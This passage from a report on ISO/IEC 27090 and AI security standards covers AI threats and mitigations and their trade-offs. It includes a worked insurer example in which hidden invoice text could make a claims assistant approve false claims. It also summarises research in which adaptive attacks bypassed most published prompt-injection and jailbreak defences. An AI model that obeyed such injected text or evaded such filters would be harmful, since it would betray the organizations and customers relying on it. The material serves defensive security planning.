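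Prompt injection and output injection often occur together, with the injected prompt causing the injected output. But output injection exploits an old weakness in ordinary software, where a program trusts text from elsewhere, so it is probably the easiest of the eight threats to detect. Security tools have recognized scripts and suspicious links in web traffic for many years, and they can do so without analyzing the model.

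IsecT counts at least a dozen threats, so four or more remain unnamed. *Agentic AI Security Gaps in ISO/IEC 27090* (Cowper, 2026), which a vendor of controls for AI agents wrote about the final draft, lists the same eight and no others. None of the eight is mainly about making a system unavailable, although the gibberish backdoor shows that poisoning can have that effect. OWASP separately lists resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads a model with requests that take a lot of computation. This threat is well known, so it would be surprising if the standard omitted it.

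### Accidents, insiders and harm to others

IsecT's main objection is that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and gives little space to accidents, including power problems. ISO27001security's June post said the standard also gives little space to insiders and to harm beyond the organization that owns the AI, "not least, humankind and the biosphere". IsecT kept most of this criticism in its account of the published text.

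The scope of ISO/IEC 27090 partly explains why it does not cover threats such as power cuts in full. The standard is about threats and compromises specific to AI, and a power cut is not specific to AI. ISO's abstract adds that established cybersecurity practices remain essential, and clause 5 is about applying information security. The risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001 already covers unintentional harm. A second full treatment of backups and power supplies would have made ISO/IEC 27090 longer without adding much.

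This works less well for accidents that only AI systems have. Suppose the firm's staff fine-tune a chatbot on a folder of letters without noticing that they contain clients' names and debts. A customer asks an innocent question, and the chatbot repeats one of the letters. The firm has leaked confidential data without being attacked. Its risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001 should have covered this, but could do so only if somebody knew that models can repeat their training data, which is the kind of specialist knowledge ISO/IEC 27090 exists to provide.

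The gap is narrower in practice, because many accidents have the same effect as an attack. A corrupted document affects training the same way whether it came from a criminal or a faulty web crawler. An organization that checks its data for poisoning will also find some of its own mistakes. SC 42's robustness series covers some of the rest, but a security department may never read it.

The objection about insiders is mostly about emphasis. The scope does not exclude them, and nearly every attack in the standard is easier from inside. An employee who prepares training data can tamper with it without planting documents on the web, and an engineer with access to the model file can copy it without sending thousands of queries. Existing controls on access rights and separation of duties apply to both. According to ISO27001security, the draft privacy standard explicitly includes insider risk. An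 organization can close most of this gap by asking what a member of its own staff would need to carry out each attack.

The objection is strongest for harm to third parties, because an ISMS, too, is about what matters to the organization. Membership inference may seriously harm a person whose data was used to train a model while barely affecting the model's owner. ISO/IEC 27091 should help with privacy, but a company with only an ISMS does not have to carry out the wider impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001.

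IsecT reads both SC 27 texts as excluding criminals' use of AI to write phishing messages. The companies targeted can treat these messages as ordinary phishing under ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 27090 contains little about the responsibility to those companies of the developer whose AI model wrote the messages, since nobody has attacked the developer's own system.

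## Mitigations in ISO/IEC 27090:2026 and a worked example

Clause 7 of ISO/IEC 27090 covers mitigations and how they interact. Mitigations are measures that make an attack less likely, less harmful or easier to detect. Neither IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* nor the official scope names any individual mitigation in the clause. The clause almost certainly includes some form of monitoring, because the standard explains how to detect each threat. It probably also includes the other measures described below, which are well known, but no public account confirms that any of them is there.

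Free guides cover the same ground. A 2024 slide by van der Veer's employer, Software Improvement Group, sorts the controls into groups that include supply chain management, monitoring with rate limits and access control, data science measures, keeping data to a minimum, and limiting the effect of the model's behaviour. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), from a European standards organization for telecommunications, starts from the workflow of machine learning and treats attacks on training separately. Most of the measures in such guides belong to one of seven kinds:

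| Mitigation | What the organization does | Main threats | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of data sources | Restricts and checks what goes into training | Data and model poisoning | Misses poison that looks like ordinary data |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on altered inputs | Evasion | Covers only the kinds of change used in training |
| Differential privacy | Limits the effect of any one record on the model | Membership inference | Makes the model less accurate |
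| Limits on queries and outputs | Caps the number of queries and hides details such as scores | Model stealing, membership inference, model inversion | Slows a patient attacker but does not stop one |
| Input filtering | Blocks or flags suspicious inputs | Prompt injection, evasion | False alarms, and attackers who rephrase |
| Least privilege | Gives the system only the access its task needs | Prompt injection, output injection | Makes the system less useful |
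| Monitoring | Records activity and looks for signs of attack | All, to some extent | May notice an attack only after the damage |

### Measures during development

According to MinnaLearn's *technical solutions to mitigate attacks*, a page from an online course, cleaning the data before training is generally the most effective measure against poisoning, but it sometimes fails or is impossible. A developer can then test the finished model for a backdoor with a method similar to an evasion attack, by searching for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same answer. Such a change may be the attacker's trigger.

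In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed. If a filter removed 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker would need to plant 2,500 for 250 to get through, which is more work but still feasible on the open web. Control of sources instead limits who can contribute data. The developer lists each data set, records where it came from and who can edit it, and keeps a digital fingerprint of the approved version. This is practical for a bank's own loan records but much less so for text from millions of websites.

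Adversarial training builds the search for a harmful input into training itself:

minimize over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for evasion. Each training step first attacks the current model by finding the change δ that raises the loss most, as far as the search can tell, and then adjusts θ so that the model gets the altered example right. If each attack takes ten steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation. The model learns to resist only changes within the limit ε.

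Differential privacy is a mathematical promise about training. Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A training method M has differential privacy if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In this formula, ε is the privacy budget and δ is a very small allowance for failure. These symbols are customary but unrelated to the ε and δ in evasion. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and if it is close to zero, anyone who studies the finished model learns almost nothing about whether a given record was in the data.

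The training software calculates how each example would change the model and caps the size of that change at a fixed maximum. It then adds random noise to the combined change. The cap limits how much any single example can influence the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

The definition also sets a ceiling on membership inference. Whatever test an attacker uses, the share of members it catches cannot exceed e^ε times its false alarm rate, plus δ. The strict test in the earlier tax example caught 5% of members and wrongly flagged one non-member in 10,000. With the same false alarm rate and a negligible δ, the ceilings are:

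| Privacy budget ε | e^ε | Most members any test can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | No useful limit |

Real attacks usually perform below these ceilings, so a model trained with a budget of ε = 8 may still be quite private in practice, but its developer can no longer prove this from the definition alone. A buyer whose supplier advertises "differential privacy" should therefore ask for the value of ε.

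### Measures in operation

A limit on queries slows an attacker down. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 4,000 queries to copy a model that showed only its decisions. With a limit of 20 queries a day per account, that takes 200 days with one account but only four days with 50. Hiding the model's scores also hampers the simplest membership test, but an attacker willing to make many more queries can still estimate the model's confidence by gradually altering a record until the decision changes.

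Least privilege, a principle much older than AI, means giving each person or program only the access it needs. For a language model connected to other software, an organization has to decide which files the model can open, which tools it can use, and what it can do without a person's approval. The software around the model has to enforce these limits, because a successful prompt injection can override limits that exist only in the model's instructions.

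Monitoring works best when a system's normal behaviour is narrow. If a program should open only one file per task, an attempt to open a second is a clear sign that something is wrong. An odd question to a public chatbot means little, because people ask it all sorts of questions.

Organizations can also leave out data that the system does not need, so that there is less to steal. The draft of ISO/IEC 27091, the companion standard on privacy, discusses data minimization along with encryption and anonymization, according to IsecT.

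### When one mitigation weakens another

Adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested image classifiers trained with six defences against evasion. All six made it easier to tell whether a given image had been in the training data. The largest effects on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, came from the most common form of adversarial training:

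| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on new images | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Correct on new images altered by an attacker | 0% | 46.6% |
| Membership guesses that were right | 57.4% | 75.7% |
| Advantage over guessing at random | 14.9% | 51.3% |

The bottom row is twice the difference between the attacker's share of correct guesses and the 50% expected from random guessing. On this scale, 0% means the model leaks nothing, and 100% means the attacker is always right.

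The leak occurs because training forces the model to give the right answer in a small region around every training image, which requires learning those images very thoroughly. The adversarially trained model got 96% of altered training images right, but only 47% of altered new ones. An attacker can use this gap by altering an image and checking whether the model stays confident. The leak also grew with the strength of the defence. When Song and colleagues allowed changes of only 2 brightness levels out of 255, instead of 8, the share of right guesses fell to 66.5%.

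The test used small image classifiers and measured only average accuracy, so the results do not show that every robust model leaks this much. They do show that a team measuring only its own target, such as resistance to evasion, can make another problem worse without noticing. Leakage hardly matters for a model that recognizes traffic signs, but a hospital whose model reads scans has to care about both leakage and evasion.

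Differential privacy is an obvious way to repair the leak, but it and adversarial training can interfere with each other. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024), a survey, cites one experiment in which the combination did worse on new data. It also cites work that rewrote the training objective to include both without breaking the privacy guarantee. Adversarial training can also suppress watermarks, which are hidden marks that an owner puts in a data set to show later that someone trained a model on it. Defences tend to conflict less when one is applied during training and the other afterwards.

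Differential privacy has a drawback even when used alone. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start and a privacy budget of 2. The report on the model, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a test on about a million samples of its training text. The team gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorization, although every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some.

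But VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, while the similar-sized Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8% and Gemma 3 scored 71.3%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy probably does not account for the whole difference. Google itself compared VaultGemma with ordinary models from about five years earlier.

The guarantee is also limited to single sequences of 1,024 tokens, but the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Each copy counts separately, so in the worst case a repeated document has an effective budget of 14, which sets no useful limit on membership inference.

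Most organizations will fine-tune an existing model, and differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy there too. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 classified 90.1% of news items correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 75.3% with a privacy budget of 3. Loosening the budget to 8 raised accuracy only to 77.1%. By the ceilings above, it also raised the share of members that a strict test could catch from at most 0.2% to at most 30%. In this case, a developer who uses differential privacy seems better off with a small budget.

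The lost accuracy can also take the form of false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI topics, most of which could not have been covered in the model's original training data. They then had the model write an article on each topic and checked its claims against the original. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% with a privacy budget of 16 and 31.6% with a budget of 8, the strictest setting. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so with a budget of 8 it seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics.

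For the AI topics, the drop at a budget of 16 was too small to rule out chance, but the corresponding drop for science articles was statistically significant. Ramesh and colleagues also found that the private models made things up in place of what they had failed to learn. Perplexity, the usual measure of quality in such experiments, did not reveal the problem, and the private models often scored better on it.

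### Prompt injection defences and attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. This overstates the defence's strength, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the defences dealt mainly with jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules, and the other ten dealt mainly with prompt injection.

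The attackers used automated search, in which software proposes an attack, observes the result and revises it, sometimes thousands of times. Over 500 people also took part in an online competition to beat the defences. For most of the 12 defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but the automated attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of them.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
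|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

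Attacks from a fixed list had succeeded at rates as low as 1% against the two methods that rearrange the prompt and 2% against MetaSecAlign. From those figures alone, a buyer would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Attackers got past every filter that Nasr and colleagues tested, even when several were used together.

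These percentages are closer to the chance that a well-equipped attacker eventually finds a way in than to the chance that a single malicious e-mail works. The attackers had a great deal of computing power, and when searching for ways past the filters they could see how suspicious each attempt was rated, which an outsider often cannot. The tests used different sets of tasks, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove that it is better than the others. The tests are also more than a year old, and both models and defences have changed since.

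Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on a defence just because it did well on a public list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers. None of the 12 defences reduced the system's access, so the tests are not evidence against least privilege.

### An insurer adds a claims assistant

The following example and all its figures are invented. An insurer has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers its claims department. It also runs an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 but has no certificate for it yet. It wants an assistant, built on a rented language model, to read the invoices, letters and photographs customers send. In the first design, the assistant can search all claims files, e-mail customers, and approve payments of up to €2,000 by itself.

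OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* recommends a security and privacy risk analysis for every AI project, which can take place before development starts. The insurer does it at this point, while changing the design is still cheap. The security team starts by listing the assets:

- the documents that customers submit, some with medical details
- the existing claims and policy files
- the assistant's instructions and its search index
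- the account the assistant uses to open files, send e-mail and approve payments
- the logs of what it has done
- the rented model, which the supplier controls.

A conventional inventory would probably include the files and the logs. It could easily miss the account, which turns out to matter most.

Next, the team goes through the threats in ISO/IEC 27090, rates the likelihood and consequence of each from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ratings. Under the insurer's existing rules, any score above 8 needs treatment. The team adds one accident to the list, because ISO/IEC 27001 covers accidents too.

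| Threat | What could happen | Likelihood | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text hidden in an invoice makes the assistant approve a false claim or e-mail out another customer's file | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Output injection | A harmful script or link in the assistant's answer reaches the claims software | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Accidental mix-up | The assistant puts one customer's details in a letter to another | 3 | 4 | 12 |
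| Evasion | A slightly altered photograph makes the assistant see damage that a person would not | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Data or model poisoning | The supplier's model has a backdoor | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Model stealing | A competitor copies the assistant's decisions by sending in test claims | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Membership inference, model inversion | Someone extracts records from the supplier's training data, which includes no claims | 1 | 1 | 1 |

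Each score is the product of two judgments, so it is still a judgment rather than a measurement. The 1 for the likelihood of poisoning is little more than a guess, because the insurer cannot inspect the model's training data. It accepts the score but asks the supplier for evidence of its checks. The bottom row scores low because the insurer chose not to fine-tune the model on old claims. If it did, its customers' records would be in the training data, and it would have to consider differential privacy and its effect on accuracy.

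### What a filter can and cannot do for the insurer

The team first considers using a filter to defend against prompt injection. A vendor offers one that detects 90% of malicious inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The assistant will handle 100,000 queries a month, each with a customer's document, and the team assumes that 10 of them will be malicious.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
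| 10 malicious queries | 9 | 1 |
| 99,990 harmless queries | About 1,000 | About 98,990 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, which is less than 1%. If staff spend three minutes on each, the false alarms take 50 hours a month. Most people would start to skim after the first hundred or so false ones.

One missed attack a month might seem tolerable, but it assumes that an attacker who fails gives up. Someone whose invoice gets rejected can reword the hidden text and send it again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

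1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or about 65%.

A filter that detected 99% of attempts would cut this to about 10%, but after 69 attempts the attacker would again have an even chance. Real attempts are not independent. Resending the same document will usually get the same result, but an attacker who learns from each rejection, like those in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, should do better than the formula predicts. Even if a document passes the filter, the model may ignore the hidden instruction, though the insurer can't count on that.

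The team judges that the filter lowers the likelihood from 4 to 3. This reduces the score from 20 to 15, which is still far above the limit because a single successful attack could expose any customer's medical file.

### Limiting the damage through permissions

The team therefore goes back to the design and changes what the assistant is able to do:

- A gateway, an ordinary program outside the model, opens only the file for the claim in hand. The assistant cannot search the others.
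- The assistant can no longer send e-mail or approve payments. It drafts a recommendation, and a claims handler decides.
- The claims software displays the draft as plain text, so scripts do not run and links do not work.
- The gateway records every request and raises an alarm if the assistant asks for any other file.

An attacker can still get a malicious instruction to the model. But if the model follows it, it writes a misleading draft about the attacker's own claim, and the employee who reads the draft also has the invoice. The team therefore leaves the likelihood at 4 and lowers the consequence from 5 to 2. The new score is 8, which the insurer can accept without assuming anything about how well the filter works.

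The same changes help prevent the accident, since the assistant cannot mix in details from a file it cannot open. They also make monitoring easier, because the gateway only has to compare two claim numbers, whereas the filter has to judge 100,000 varied documents. In normal operation the assistant does not need another claim's file, so false alarms should be rare and every alarm is worth investigating.

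The filter still has some use. Since a handler now looks at every claim, the software can show the filter's warning next to the draft instead of sending it to a separate team, and a false alarm then takes seconds to dismiss. The insurer also adds a rule that once the filter flags a document, all later documents from that customer go straight to a handler, bypassing the assistant. An attacker then gets one attempt instead of ten, and the chance of getting past the filter falls from 65% to 10%. An attacker with several policies gets several attempts, but each policy costs money and leaves a record.

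After weeks of sensible drafts, a handler may approve the next one without reading the invoice. Each month, the insurer therefore has handlers assess 200 randomly chosen claims before they see the drafts, and compares their assessments with the drafts. This also catches some altered photographs, so the team lowers the likelihood of evasion to 2 and its score to 6.

These measures remove automatic payment, which was probably a large part of the reason for buying the assistant. The insurer could restore some of it later, for example by letting the assistant approve claims of up to €100, with the payment system enforcing a total limit of €5,000 a month. Attackers could then take at most €5,000 a month through automatic approvals, however good they were at prompt injection. A filter cannot guarantee such a limit, so the permissions have to limit the damage, and the insurer should set them on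 the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control what the assistant does.

### The insurer's records

The chosen measures now go into the Statement of Applicability. Most of the controls are already there for other reasons, so the team mainly adds the assistant to the explanations. Advisera's *How to handle artificial intelligence threats using ISO 27001* lists the first five controls in this extract among the most common ones for AI:

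| Control | Reason for including it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.9 Inventory of information and other associated assets | The assistant's account, instructions and index need owners | In place |
| A.5.14 Information transfer | The assistant must not send data outside | In place |
| A.5.15 Access control | The gateway limits the assistant to one claim file | In place |
| A.5.19 Information security in supplier relationships | The supplier must report incidents and announce model changes | In place |
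| A.8.25 Secure development life cycle | Security tests come before launch and after each model change | In place |
| A.8.16 Monitoring activities | The gateway's alarms need investigation | In place |
| Additional control: prompt injection test by people who know the defences | The 93 reference controls do not include attacks on language models | Due before launch |

The last row follows from the results of Nasr and colleagues. A test with a fixed list of attacks would be cheaper and would probably produce a reassuring number. The extract omits adversarial training and differential privacy. Neither is among the 93 controls, so the insurer does not have to justify leaving them out, but the team notes in its risk treatment plan that it does not train the model.

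ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a parallel set of records. The insurer can link the two sets instead of copying text from one to the other:

| Information security record | Matching record under ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Asset list | Purpose of the assistant, and the insurer's role as developer of the assistant and customer of the model supplier |
| Threats and scores | AI risk assessment, which refers to these scores and adds risks without an attacker, such as wrong advice on unusual claims |
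| Consequences for the insurer | Impact assessment, covering customers whose claims the assistant gets wrong |
| Risk treatment plan and Statement of Applicability | AI risk treatment plan and a separate Statement of Applicability, checked against the 38 controls |
| Test results and gateway alarms | The same evidence, used to monitor the AI system |

The impact assessment reveals an effect on honest customers that the security team had no reason to look for. Each month the filter wrongly flags 1,000 of their documents, and all later documents from those customers go to a slower queue. A trial shows that the filter flags letters in foreign languages three times as often as others. If a tenth of all letters are in a foreign language, they account for a quarter of the false alarms. The insurer decides to add staff to the slower queue and have the vendor correct the filter.

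Both sets of records depend on the assistant's permissions staying the same. If the claims department asks six months later to let the assistant send its own letters, the insurer has to redo the risk assessment before it agrees, even though the change may take a developer only an afternoon. The score of 8 for prompt injection was based on the assistant being unable to send anything.

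## From guidance to testable requirements, 2023 to 2026

The insurer's auditor can check that a prompt injection test took place. But ISO/IEC 27090 only gives guidance, so it sets no result that the assistant must achieve, and another company considering the same assistant would want to know whether it had achieved one. Committees in ISO, IEC and Europe are working on the five documents below, which could help. As far as public catalogues show, none had been published as a finished standard by autumn 2026.

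| Project | Committee | What it would add | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 26160 | SC 27 | Rules for evaluating AI functions under the Common Criteria | First working draft due 12 June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25959 | SC 27 | A scale for how hard it is to attack deep learning | Working draft, comments due 31 July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | SC 42, with ISO's committee on conformity assessment | A framework for designing AI certification schemes | Committee draft, comments due 29 January 2026 |
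| ISO/IEC 27091 | SC 27 | Guidance on privacy in AI systems | Final draft (FDIS), registered 13 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | JTC 21 of CEN and CENELEC | Cybersecurity requirements for the EU's AI Act | Public enquiry, closed in mid-July 2026 |

### What a certificate or a law needs

A product certificate is a third party's statement that a particular product meets stated requirements. It means little unless a product can fail those requirements and two laboratories examining the same product would normally reach the same verdict.

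Advice is hard to test because developers can follow it in very different ways. Suppose a standard recommends that developers check where their training data came from. One developer might record the source of every data set and keep a digital fingerprint of each approved version, while another might just e-mail its supplier, who replies that everything is fine. Both can say they followed the advice. A testable version might require developers to keep such records for every data set, and require the laboratory to pick 20 sets and compare their fingerprints with the records. The second developer would fail because it has no records.

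A company can make advice checkable by writing it into a contract or its own Statement of Applicability. But every company will word it differently, so a buyer cannot compare the results.

In the EU, following a standard brings a presumption of compliance with a law only if the standard is harmonised. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a standard gets that status after the European standards organizations publish it, the Commission finds that it matches the law, and its reference is printed in the EU's Official Journal. A company can show an authority that it followed ISO/IEC 27090, which may help, but the authority does not have to accept this as proof of compliance.

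SC 27 cannot add a certification scheme to its guidance on its own. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2024) noted that any project with elements of conformity assessment needs approval from CASCO, ISO's conformity assessment committee, before work begins. SC 42 and CASCO are jointly writing ISO/IEC 42007, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ISO/IEC 42007 is a framework for people who design certification schemes for AI, so someone would still have to write the scheme and its requirements.

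### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

A scheme of this kind has existed for ordinary IT products since the 1990s. Makers of smart cards, firewalls and operating systems have their products evaluated under the Common Criteria, and about 30 countries recognize each other's certificates within certain limits. ISO/IEC 15408 contains the criteria, and ISO/IEC 18045 describes how evaluators apply them.

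Take a hypothetical terminal that opens an office door when it recognizes an employee's face. Its evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The maker writes a security target. This document names the exact product and version under evaluation, called the target of evaluation, and lists the threats it should withstand and the assumptions about its surroundings. It then states the security functions in standard wording, mostly from a catalogue in Part 2 of ISO/IEC 15408. One function might lock the terminal after five failed attempts.
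2. The maker selects assurance requirements from Part 3. These set out what evidence the laboratory will see, such as design documents and test records, and how hard it will try to break in.
3. A licensed laboratory does the evaluation. ISO/IEC 18045 divides each assurance requirement into work units, which are small tasks that each end in a verdict. In one, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses in this kind of product. In another, the evaluator attacks the terminal.
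4. A certification body, often a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

This evaluation comes much closer to testing the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, because the laboratory attacks the terminal. But the certificate's value depends on the security target. If the maker assumes that a guard watches the door, the laboratory can disregard attacks that a guard would stop, so the certificate doesn't cover those attacks for a buyer who has no guard.

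### ISO/IEC 26160: evaluating AI functions

Parts of this method fit AI badly. An evaluator can check that the terminal locks after five failures, but the requirement that it open only for employees can be met only to some degree, because every face recognition system occasionally confuses two people. Source code is also less informative than usual, because the program that runs a neural network may be short and correct while the terminal's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from data. If the maker retrains the model every month, the certified version is soon out of date.

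WG 3, the SC 27 working group on security evaluation, has been studying such problems since April 2024. The group's *Liaison Statement* (2026) calls this study, PWI 25240, an "incubator" for projects on evaluating AI. ISO/IEC 26160 and ISO/IEC 25959 both came out of the study.

ISO/IEC 26160 would add to the Common Criteria rather than replace them. According to ISO, it will provide AI-specific application notes for the relevant assurance requirements and work units. Evaluators use such notes to apply existing rules to unfamiliar products. For instance, the rules already require a maker to track a product's parts, and a note could list the training data and the learned numbers among the parts of the door terminal.

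The document also "considers" a new class of functional requirements for AI, a cautious verb that may or may not lead to a finished catalogue. Such a class would matter more than the notes. Without standard wording for a function such as resisting altered inputs, each maker has to devise its own, and two certified terminals may have promised quite different things. (ISO's abstract places the existing functional requirements in Part 3 of ISO/IEC 15408. This looks like a slip, since they are in Part 2.)

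The vote on the proposal closed on 16 November 2025, according to the Serbian national body's catalogue (ISS, *ISO/IEC NP 26160*). At its Nuremberg meeting in March 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) asked the editors for a first working draft by 12 June, with comments due by 31 July. If the project takes as long after its proposal vote as ISO/IEC 27090 did, it will be finished in April 2030.

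The underlying standards, ISO/IEC 15408 and 18045, are also being revised. SC 27 had planned to publish the new editions in June 2025, but some parts were still in their final ballot in March 2026. WG 3 is studying whether the target of evaluation is still the right concept, since it assumes a product that customers install on their own premises and may not fit cloud services or AI. WG 3 mentions a new definition as one possible solution, and the study got another six months in March 2026. A laboratory would probably have to settle what counts as the product before it could examine a model that runs on a supplier's servers and that the supplier may replace at any time.

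### Attack potential, and why AI strains it

An attacker with enough time and money can break almost any product, so an evaluator has to decide how much effort an attack can require before it no longer counts against the product. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators do this by scoring each attack's "attack potential", the effort an attacker would need. The points below come from version 3.1 of the evaluation methodology, the freely available counterpart of ISO/IEC 18045.

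| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day | 19 for over six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for several kinds of expert |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for closely guarded secrets |
| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited | 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard | 9 for several custom-made kinds |

The evaluator adds up the points for each attack that works, and the easiest attack decides the result. If that attack scores below 10, the product fails at every level. A score of 10 to 13 means the product withstands attackers with "basic" potential, 14 to 19 means "enhanced-basic", 20 to 24 means "moderate", and 25 or more means "high".

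Now suppose an expert wants the door terminal to mistake them for an employee. They plan to do this by wearing spectacles with a printed pattern, which is a form of evasion. They have a program that searches for a suitable pattern and a copy of the recognition model, which the maker gives to installers under a confidentiality agreement. The search takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, on one computer. Testing the spectacles takes an afternoon at a terminal.

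The expert could also rent 1,000 computers for an hour. At €1 per computer per hour, either search costs €1,000. Later, somebody publishes a tool that finds a pattern within a day on a home computer without the maker's files, and a moderately skilled person uses it.

| Factor | One computer | 1,000 rented computers | Published tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
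| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 or 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **14 or 10** | **4** |

The uncertain score is the one for equipment. The methodology gives hundreds of linked PCs as an example of specialized equipment, worth 4 points. That made sense when an attacker had to assemble them, but today anyone with a credit card can rent them. A laboratory that follows the example gets a total of 14 points and the terminal keeps its level, but if the laboratory treats rented computers as standard equipment, the total is 10 and the terminal drops a level. Two competent laboratories could therefore reach different verdicts on the same product, which a certification scheme is supposed to prevent.

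Time is a poor measure of effort here because an attacker can shorten a search that splits into independent trials by paying to run more of them at once, and the table has no row for money. Expertise has also become harder to score. If a layman has an AI model write the search program, the evaluator has to decide whether to score the layman's expertise or the model's.

The maker's choices can also lower the total. If it had built the terminal on a freely downloadable model, the attacker would need no confidential files, and every total except the last would fall by 3. With rented computers scored as standard, the terminal would then have 7 points and fail.

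Published tools were already a problem for other products, since a published program that exploits a firewall flaw lowers the score in the same way. But a firewall's maker can usually correct the flaw and ask for a new evaluation. As the experiments on adversarial training showed, a model's maker may be able to reduce evasion only partly, and with some loss of accuracy.

Success rates do not fit the table neatly either. If the spectacles work on one attempt in 50 and the terminal locks after five attempts a day, the attacker needs a week for an even chance of getting in. The extra week adds one point for time and three for longer access, so the published tool would score 8 instead of 4, and the terminal would still fail. Failure may be the right result for a terminal that controls a door, but a one-in-50 error would hardly matter in a product that only sorts holiday photographs.

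ISO/IEC 25959 is an attempt to adapt the scale. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 describes it as an attack potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, with face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance as examples. The smart card industry has for years had its own table, which scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out, so evaluators can distinguish an attack that was hard to invent from one that is hard to repeat. A similar split would help with the door terminal, but no public source shows whether the draft includes one.

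Others can use the table "where desired", but WG 3 did not design it for language models, so it may be of little use for the insurer's claims assistant. A prompt injection attack needs no special equipment and often no access beyond an e-mail address, so most of its points would have to come from time and expertise, the two factors that automation affects most.

The table was still incomplete in March 2026, when ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 asked experts for further attack scenarios by 15 May. An updated draft was due on 12 June. Naruki Kai of Japan edits the text with six co-editors, three of whom also work on ISO/IEC 26160, which should help prevent accidental contradictions between the two projects.

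### ISO/IEC 27091: privacy guidance

ISO/IEC 27091 is guidance, like ISO/IEC 27090, so nothing will be certifiable against it. It describes the same attacks from the perspective of the people whose data the system uses.

Its main clauses cover a framework for analysing privacy risks, the privacy of AI models, and privacy at each stage of the life cycle. An annex provides a template for use cases. It overlaps with ISO/IEC 27090 in the clause on models, which covers the inference and poisoning attacks described earlier. According to ISO27001security, it recommends measures such as limiting access, replacing names with codes, and filtering inputs and outputs.

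An organization can test for these attacks once and use the results under both standards, though it may draw different conclusions under each. The accounting firm's security team may consider a membership test that exposes five penalized clients a minor incident, but a privacy assessment has to start with how the leak affects those clients.

The draft AI privacy standard refers readers to ISO/IEC 27090 for wider questions of security management. In December 2025, ISO27001security commented that the draft's scope was "rather academic and constrained". Among the omissions it listed was how a company should respond when people whose data helped to train a model withdraw their consent and demand that the company delete the data. Removing a record from a database is easy, but the trained model may still reflect it, and training a new model without the record can be expensive.

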